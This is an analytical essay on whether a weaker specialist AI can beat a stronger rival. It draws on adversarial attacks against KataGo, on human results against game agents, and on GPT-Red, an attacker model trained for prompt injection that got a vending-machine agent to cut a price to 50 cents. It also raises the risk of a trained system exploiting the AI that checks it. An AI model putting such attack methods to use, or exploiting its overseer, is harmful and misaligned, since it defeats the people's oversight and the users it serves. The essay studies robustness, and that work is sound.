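A single order of strength predicts this, but averages over rating groups can hide a low-rated specialist, so the records of individual opponents are more informative. None of the 24 opponents who played the agent at least ten times won half of their games. The closest were an opponent who won nine of 21 games and shimatetsu, who won 17 of 42.

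The strongest programs on the ladder also form a consistent order. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against zero v3, an earlier learned agent, and lost the other because of a connection failure. Zero v3 won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, which follows hand-written rules. The new agent won all 13 of its games against Human.exe.

The ladder matched players automatically, and people chose how often to play. One account, Mithraaaa, played more than a fifth of the agent's games during the trial, while most of the agent's 173 opponents played it fewer than ten times. A player who was especially good at beating the agent could have gone unnoticed among these occasional opponents.

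### Luck or adaptation?

People won 18% of their games against the Generals.io agent, a far higher share than the public won against OpenAI Five. That rate doesn't by itself suggest a weakness. Even a perfect player loses some games when players have hidden information, because the minimax theorem guarantees only an average result.

Sokota and colleagues explain that strong Stratego play requires a lot of randomness, so competent players beat top players more often than they would in chess. Randomness can also make the gap between two players smaller than their results against a third would suggest. Results can then deviate from the Elo formula without forming a cycle. In Generals.io, the maps are random and players have to work out where the enemy base is, so a weaker player can sometimes win with a lucky guess. Players rated below 80 won 12% of their games against the agent, more likely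 by chance than because so many of them shared a secret method.

If people were learning to exploit a program, their share of wins should grow with experience. Three comparisons allow a rough check:

- Mithraaaa and shimatetsu reached the same peak rating during the trial. Mithraaaa played the agent 256 times and won 26% of the games, while shimatetsu played it only 50 times and won 36%.
- During the trial, the two together won 28% of their games against the agent. In 15 further games up to 20 September, against the same unchanged agent, they won three, or 20%.
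- In Barrage Stratego, a shorter version with eight pieces a side, Niemeijer scored 45% over 50 games against a version of Ataraxos that didn't search, counting draws as half. Niemeijer then scored 33% over 50 games against a version that did. Both versions arranged their pieces in the same way, so Niemeijer already knew something about the second one.

None of these comparisons shows a benefit from experience. The first two involve too few games to rule out a modest benefit, and in the third the program's improvement may have hidden whatever Niemeijer had learned. Luck and ordinary skill can account for the humans' wins, but the records don't allow their effects to be separated exactly from that of experience. Doing so would require many players of equal strength, some with long experience of the program and some with none.

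### Why people may miss a weakness

KataGo's history suggests that open play is not a reliable way to find an agent's weaknesses. Professionals used KataGo for years, apparently without discovering the cyclic attack, which the adversary needed about a million games to find. Niemeijer played only 20 games against Ataraxos, and the average team played only between two and three against OpenAI Five.

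People also tend to quit the games where such an attack would appear. The Go adversary usually seems to be losing badly until shortly before the capture, so a player who resigns when the position looks hopeless would never reach it. The public abandoned 43% of its games against OpenAI Five, so many unusual plans may never have had time to work.

Speed is another advantage that can hide a program's strategic flaws. OpenAI Five receives all the visible information about the game at every step, while a human has to click on different parts of the map to see it. The Generals.io agent takes about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, well within the half-second limit, and doesn't tire. A person may know a good plan against such a program but fail to carry it out quickly enough.

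Random variation also makes a weakness harder to exploit repeatedly. Ataraxos chooses a new random arrangement of pieces for each game, and Generals.io provides a new map, so an opponent can't replay a winning sequence. A general method that works in many positions, like the cyclic attack in Go, could still work.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. Shin received a two-stone handicap, so two black stones were on the board before KataGo made its first move as White. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention the handicap.

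The Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) values the two stones at about 17 points. A Hong Kong report, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026), puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%. Such percentages are based on both sides playing well from then on, so they overstate a human's chances against a stronger player.

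Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. The second game took 4 hours and 50 minutes, of which KataGo can't have used more than about 50 minutes.

Neither newspaper reports what hardware KataGo ran on, which determines how many visits it could make in 20 seconds. At the speed Wang and colleagues report for high-end consumer hardware, it could make at most about 55,000 visits. They think KataGo needs only about 128 for superhuman play, so too little search is unlikely to explain the result unless the match computer was very slow.

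The games went as follows:

1. Shin lost the first game heavily. 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, attributes the defeat to an unexpected move by KataGo early on.
2. Shin won the second by 4.5 points. According to 羊城晚报, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence to settle much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin thought at one point that the game was lost. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, calls it the first win by a professional against KataGo in an official game.
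3. Shin won the third by 11.5 points. 信報財經新聞 describes a quiet contest for territory, without a large fight in the middle.

KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost. It reduced Shin's lead from about 17 or 18 points to 4.5 in the second game, and from 18.5 to 11.5 in the third. These differences are only a rough measure, because a player who is ahead may give up points for safety.

The match therefore measures an ordinary gap in strength. Go players have long used handicap stones to make games between unequal players close, and here two stones were enough for Shin to win. Without the handicap, KataGo would be the clear favourite, given its estimated lead of more than 600 Elo points over the best human. An amateur with enough extra stones can also beat a professional, but this doesn't create a cycle, because the stones change the game. A cycle would also need a third player who beats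 Shin but loses to KataGo, or another chain leading back to Shin, and nothing in the match suggests that one exists.

Three games are also too few to measure the gap precisely. If Shin had a one-in-four chance of winning each game, Shin would still win at least two of the three about 16% of the time. KataGo may also be worse at handicap games than at even ones, because its search doesn't set the traps that a human who was behind might try.

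The accounts of the two wins don't suggest that Shin used a known flaw. The cyclic attack usually produces a huge margin or a resignation, but Shin won by small margins, through a prepared opening, careful defence and accurate endgame play. 羊城晚报 notes that top humans playing with a handicap mostly have to avoid fights to keep their lead, which would make sense against any stronger opponent. Kellin Pelrine, by contrast, gave a version of KataGo a nine-stone head start and still won with the cyclic attack.

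## Could a weaker specialist beat an AI rival near the capability ceiling?

A capability ceiling is a level beyond which more training or computing power brings little improvement. AI systems near this ceiling might be nearly equal in general ability, so which of two wins could depend on how their particular strengths and weaknesses match up. If the ceiling is perfect play in a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax theorem rules out a specialist that wins on average. But a training method can also stop improving well short of perfect play, in which case the theorem doesn't rule out such a specialist.

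### Two readings of the Go result

Wang and colleagues argue that their adversary, which beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, challenges the spinning-top hypothesis. If games become more transitive as skill rises, they reason, comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive.

In the earlier example with strategies A to E, A beats all the others. Adding a single specialist, F, that beats only A brings B, C and D into the top cluster. To see why, let a and f be the equilibrium probabilities of A and F, and let r be the combined probability of B, C and D, split equally. Against this mixture, A's average payoff is r − f, F's is a − r, and B, C and D each average f − a. At equilibrium all of these are zero, so a = f = r, which gives A and F weights of 1/3 each and B, C and D weights of 1/9 each. B, C and D are in the top cluster only because they beat F.

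F doesn't have to win every game against A for this to happen. Let m be F's win rate against A minus its loss rate. The weights are then 1/(2 + m) each for A and F, and m/(2 + m) for B, C and D together. If F wins 72% of the games and there are no draws, m is 0.44 and the weights are about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. Any m above zero puts F in the top cluster, so the clusters show that the order has failed but not by how much.

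If we add R, a repaired version of A that loses to A but beats everyone else, including F, the top cluster shrinks to A, R and F, with 1/3 each. The repaired Go network likewise beat the original adversary but lost to the unrepaired network. If a new specialist then beats A and R, draws with F and loses to everyone else, the top cluster again includes B, C and D. A repair or new attack can therefore change how many strategies appear in the top cluster, even though the other strategies play as before.

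The Go result could mean that KataGo is far below the best possible play. Under the spinning top hypothesis, non-transitivity shrinks as players approach that level, and beating every human doesn't show that a program is close to it. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose losing moves in positions where the right idea is simple enough to explain to a novice. If so, the hypothesis could still be true, but it would apply only to players much better than today's Go programs.

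The other reading is that the top is wider than the samples showed. Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 agents per game, while tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10^567 strategies that behave differently. Their Go board was only 3×3, and even there the strongest agents formed clusters of more than one strategy. They also warn that a training method aimed at beating certain opponents may find a very weak specialist that does so, and they cite the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five.

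The two readings differ partly over what a strategy's height in the spinning top measures. If height means average results, KataGo is near the top, and the adversary shows that the top is wide. But KataGo is near the bottom when ranked by worst-case results, because its exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. If KataGo is simply too weak, specialists should become rare as programs approach perfect play, whereas a wide top could let them persist until the last flaw is gone, as with the chess program that errs in a single position. The evidence doesn't show which prediction is right, but on either reading a superhuman record is weak evidence that no specialist could win.

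### An argument in five steps

The case for the specialist can be set out as five claims:

1. The stronger system has a flaw.
2. The specialist can find the flaw.
3. The specialist can create the situation in which the flaw matters.
4. The stronger system doesn't correct the flaw in time.
5. One win is decisive.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. The Go experiments support the first three claims for one kind of program. Extending those three to rival AI systems is an inference, and the last two depend on features of a rivalry that a board game doesn't have.

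### Does the stronger system have a flaw?

FAR AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), takes the view that a moderately well-resourced attacker can exploit all current machine-learning systems for non-trivial tasks. It also notes that making systems more robust can reduce their performance. In 2022, a leading method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in an image reached 84% accuracy on ordinary images, which unprotected classifiers had reached four years earlier. If robustness generally reduces performance this much, the most capable systems at any given time may be especially likely to have flaws. A developer racing a rival would then have a reason to leave the flaws in, although that last step is an inference.

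Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually robust. Go is competitive, so training should reward resistance to opponents, and KataGo looks ahead before it moves. Tseng and colleagues add that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary strength and robustness, although their own repair weakened the program somewhat. Poker provides a counterexample, since nobody could win a meaningful amount from Cepheus in limit hold'em, but that required a game small enough for a computer to cover completely.

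A system might also have only a few flaws, which its developers could fix one by one. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* contrasts this with a more worrying possibility, that someone can always train a new adversary however many flaws the developers fix. Go offers examples of both. In the discussion of the essay, one of the researchers behind the KataGo attack mentions two older weaknesses of Go programs, a complicated opening sequence and a tactic called the ladder, for which developers had found targeted countermeasures. The ring weakness, by contrast, remained after nine rounds of repair.

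OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from outside board games. It describes a language model trained to attack other language models. The model specialises mainly in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent abandons its user's task. The attacking model earned rewards for making defending models fail, and the defending models earned rewards for resisting and finishing their tasks. The attacking model found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series.

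OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, GPT-Red's success rate against the new model was below 4%. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the recorded human attacks from that competition, except in one case that the researchers attribute to a grading error. It did less well on strong attacks and types of task that they had kept out of its training, with a success rate ranging from just over 50% to 89%. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

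These results are more encouraging than those from Go because the training also helped against attacks and tasks the model had not seen. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In the test it could try attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, but it had not trained against that model. The repaired Go programs also held up well against existing adversaries and lost only after researchers trained the adversaries further. The sub-4% figure therefore doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against a specialist trained to beat it.

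### Can the specialist find the flaw?

The cyclic adversary practised against frozen copies of KataGo for about a million games. Professionals who used the program for years apparently never found the weakness it exploits. A rival without a copy to practise against would be in a position more like that of the professionals.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected on these grounds to calling the result a human victory. If someone found a winning line by querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, the commenter argued, it would be doubtful whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. The essay's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers and that the match score doesn't record where their knowledge came from. The reply is right about who wins, which is what matters in a rivalry. But the specialist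 still needs extensive access to its opponent, and a developer can withhold that access by keeping its strongest system private.

A specialist may be able to practise on a system similar to its rival. The KataGo adversary won a few per cent of its games against two other Go programs without further training, and Kellin Pelrine used the same idea by hand with much more success. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. However, the researchers had given it the simulation and a description of the agent, and another specialist might have neither.

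Other results from Wallace and colleagues suggest that specialising helps only if the practice target resembles the real opponent closely enough. When they trained an attacker against nine fixed models, the attacks it found for one model often failed on the others. Attackers trained against a fixed opponent became good mainly at beating that opponent and did worse against models they had not met.

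GPT-Red is also not a weak attacker. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its additional training took about as much computing power as the same stage does for OpenAI's main models. Its success shows that strong models have flaws, but not that a much weaker system could find them. The Go adversary is weak in that it loses to amateurs, but training it still took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, which a small competitor might not be able to afford. Pelrine needed far fewer resources to learn the attack afterwards, so a weak rival might do better to copy someone else's discovery.

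### Can the specialist reach the flaw in a real contest?

David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in less than 0.1% of Go games. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, mostly by creating such a ring. An opponent who steers towards a flaw can therefore exploit it in nearly every game, even if it almost never matters in ordinary use.

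Go gives an opponent unusual influence over the course of the game, because the players alternate moves and KataGo has to answer each one. In other contests, a flaw may be easy to find but hard to exploit in play. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong agent for a simulated football game. The method repeatedly alters a starting position and keeps the versions in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference agent. It sorts these by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in, so that it collects many different failures. Some of these failures involve the offside rule. But the method sets where the ball and the players start, while an opposing team would have to bring about the same position through play.

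An opponent can also succeed with only narrow control. GPT-Red could change only one tool result or a small set of unprotected files that the defending model would read, yet it succeeded against all the older models. Rival AI systems might have similar contact when they trade with each other, read the same websites or probe each other's computer networks. Unlike KataGo, they might be able to refuse an unusual exchange, delay it or ask a person to check it. How often the specialist reaches the flaw would then depend on the safeguards around the system as well as the system itself. Wallace and colleagues note that their tests left out such safeguards and therefore overstate real attackers' success.

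### Will the stronger system adapt in time?

Researchers held KataGo fixed while the adversaries trained against it. A system that keeps learning could be a much harder target, since the repaired Go programs learned to stop each known attack with a small fraction of the computing power used to find it. Repairs can also make the next attack harder to develop. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing power against a network trained on rings than against one without that training. They think it plausible that with much more of this training, exploiting KataGo could take too much computing power to be practical.

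Wallace and colleagues let both the attacker and the defender keep learning. Later versions of the attacker did better against almost all versions of the defender, and the defender became fairly steadily more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, so neither side seems to have cycled through the same strategies. Defenders trained this way were also more robust than those trained against attackers that didn't learn.

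But a system can't respond to an attack it hasn't noticed. KataGo's estimates usually don't reflect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, so KataGo would have little reason to change its play in a first encounter. The repaired programs learned their defences from many games against the adversary, so if the real contest happens only once, the stronger system has to find the flaw beforehand.

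The developer of the stronger system has an exact copy to attack and probably more computing power than the rival, but it has to find every flaw that matters. Suppose the system has 20 flaws that are equally easy to find, each search turns up one of them at random, and the developer has repaired 19. A rival that can practise on the current version will find the one that remains. A rival with only an old, unrepaired copy has a one-in-twenty chance of picking a flaw that still works. The developer therefore protects the system better by both keeping the current version private and repairing it quickly than by doing only one. Real flaws are not equally easy to find, and a repair can introduce new ones, so the numbers only illustrate the principle.

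### Is one win enough?

The adversary won 97% of its games against an opponent that never changed. In a real rivalry, the specialist's first win might reveal its method. If the stronger system then corrected its flaw, the specialist would go back to losing, and the outcome would depend on what it had gained from that one win.

FAR AI's agenda takes this into account by counting robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This standard would allow for an attacker who could permanently trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. It would also allow for one who temporarily diverted most of a system's resources, as long as the harm was not permanent and the attacker eventually ran out of tricks. By this standard, a flaw like KataGo's would be tolerable in a contest with many rounds and small stakes, but not if a single loss could destroy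 the system or if the attacker could steal something its owner can't take back, such as the system's own weights.

A pure specialist that decisively beat the strongest system might still not end up in charge, because a best response to one opponent is often easy for others to exploit. In the six-strategy example, F beats A but loses to B, C, D and E, so if F eliminated A, one of those four would benefit.

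A rival could also combine a specialised attack with general skill. Pelrine was already a strong player before he learned the cyclic attack. A developer could likewise run a good general system and keep a specialised one to use against a single competitor. Together they would still be weaker than the leader in most respects, but unlike the adversary, they would be generally competent. The argument is therefore more plausible for organisations with several systems than for one AI system acting alone.

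### Which game does the rivalry resemble?

If rivalry between AI systems resembled Go, with two sides, fixed rules and no hidden information, a perfect strategy would exist, and no specialist could exploit a system that followed it. A weaker rival could win only if the stronger one made a mistake.

If the two sides chose in secret where to commit resources, their rivalry would be more like Blotto, where a weaker side can win even if the stronger side makes no particular mistake. Suppose there are five battlefields, and the leader has ten units and the rival has nine. However the leader divides its units, the three fields where it has fewest contain at most six in total. A rival that can predict the leader's plan can beat it by putting one more unit than the leader on each of those fields, which takes at most nine units and wins three fields out of five.

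The leader can protect itself by choosing its plan at random in the right proportions. It then does at least as well as the rival on average, because an extra unit never puts it at a disadvantage. But the rival may still win a given contest by luck, and a good average won't help the leader if that contest is decisive. In a rivalry like this, an AI system would need to be unpredictable as well as more capable.

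Real rivalries probably also have more than two sides, and the participants can change the rules. Equilibrium play doesn't protect a player from two opponents who cooperate, and a new technology can, like the dynamite move, defeat a previously perfect strategy. Different systems may also be best at different tasks, which can produce a cycle even if none of them has an unusual flaw. These factors weaken the leader's guarantee. They also weaken the specialist's position, because preparation against one opponent may lose its value when that opponent gets an ally, a new tool or an update. Of the three comparisons, this one seems closest to competition between AI developers, though that is inferred from how such organisations operate, not from the game experiments.

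Rival systems may also prefer a truce to a fight, since their interests need not be completely opposed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* considers a world in which even superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than people, never become robust. It suggests three ways this could turn out:

- The systems might frequently exploit one another, leading to chaos.
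- They might hold back for fear of retaliation, as nuclear powers do.
- They might agree not to exploit one another and modify themselves so that they keep the agreement.

The agenda describes the situation as volatile and doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is. Deterrence would require each side to be able to retaliate after a first attack, or at least to be believed able to. An agreement would require a way to check that the modifications are real. These conditions are inferred from ordinary strategic reasoning. If either could be met, a specialist might exist but never be used.

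### What people conclude from the Go result

FAR AI's researchers treat Go as a warning about AI in general. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (by Gleave, Pelrine, Tseng and two colleagues) argues that capability doesn't ensure robustness, and that a system can surpass top professionals in typical situations but do worse than an amateur in others. After the attempted repairs failed, *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) concluded that more complicated real-world settings would probably be harder still.

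Many plans for controlling advanced AI use one AI system to train or check another. The agenda's researchers worry less about rivalry between systems than about the system being trained learning to exploit the one that checks it. In that case the exploiter may be the stronger of the two. The researchers consider a system with good aims and exploitable flaws less dangerous, especially if it can improve itself enough to remove the flaws. In 2023, their personal estimates were a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before AI became powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be.

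Others have questioned or qualified the word "superhuman". The title of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* rejects the label. In *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a July 2024 Scientific American report, Adam Gleave of FAR AI prefers "typically superhuman", and Wu calls strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases. They agree about the results and differ mainly over whether the word should describe average or worst-case play. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist who was not involved in the research, warns against concluding that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time. Zhang thinks the main lesson is that researchers don't fully understand the systems they build.

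Gleave said in the same report that if researchers couldn't fix the problem in Go, there was little near-term prospect of fixing similar problems in chatbots, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. GPT-5.6's results two years later count somewhat against this pessimism, but they are strongest for prompt injection, and Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks.

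A more optimistic view is that flaws like KataGo's will disappear as AI systems become more capable. FAR AI's agenda describes one version, in which today's systems only imitate intelligence and truly intelligent ones will lack such weaknesses. FAR AI considers this plausible but very uncertain. People may have similar flaws that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and the brain's workings are difficult to inspect.

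In a more practical version, Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will then help make the next model more robust. On this view, the leader's own attackers would find its flaws before a rival could. Millions of games of self-play left KataGo's ring weakness in place, and only a deliberate search exposed it, which suggests that getting stronger isn't enough to reveal such flaws. GPT-Red is also a deliberate search. Whether it can stay ahead of rivals depends on how many flaws remain after each round and how closely those rivals can study the latest model.
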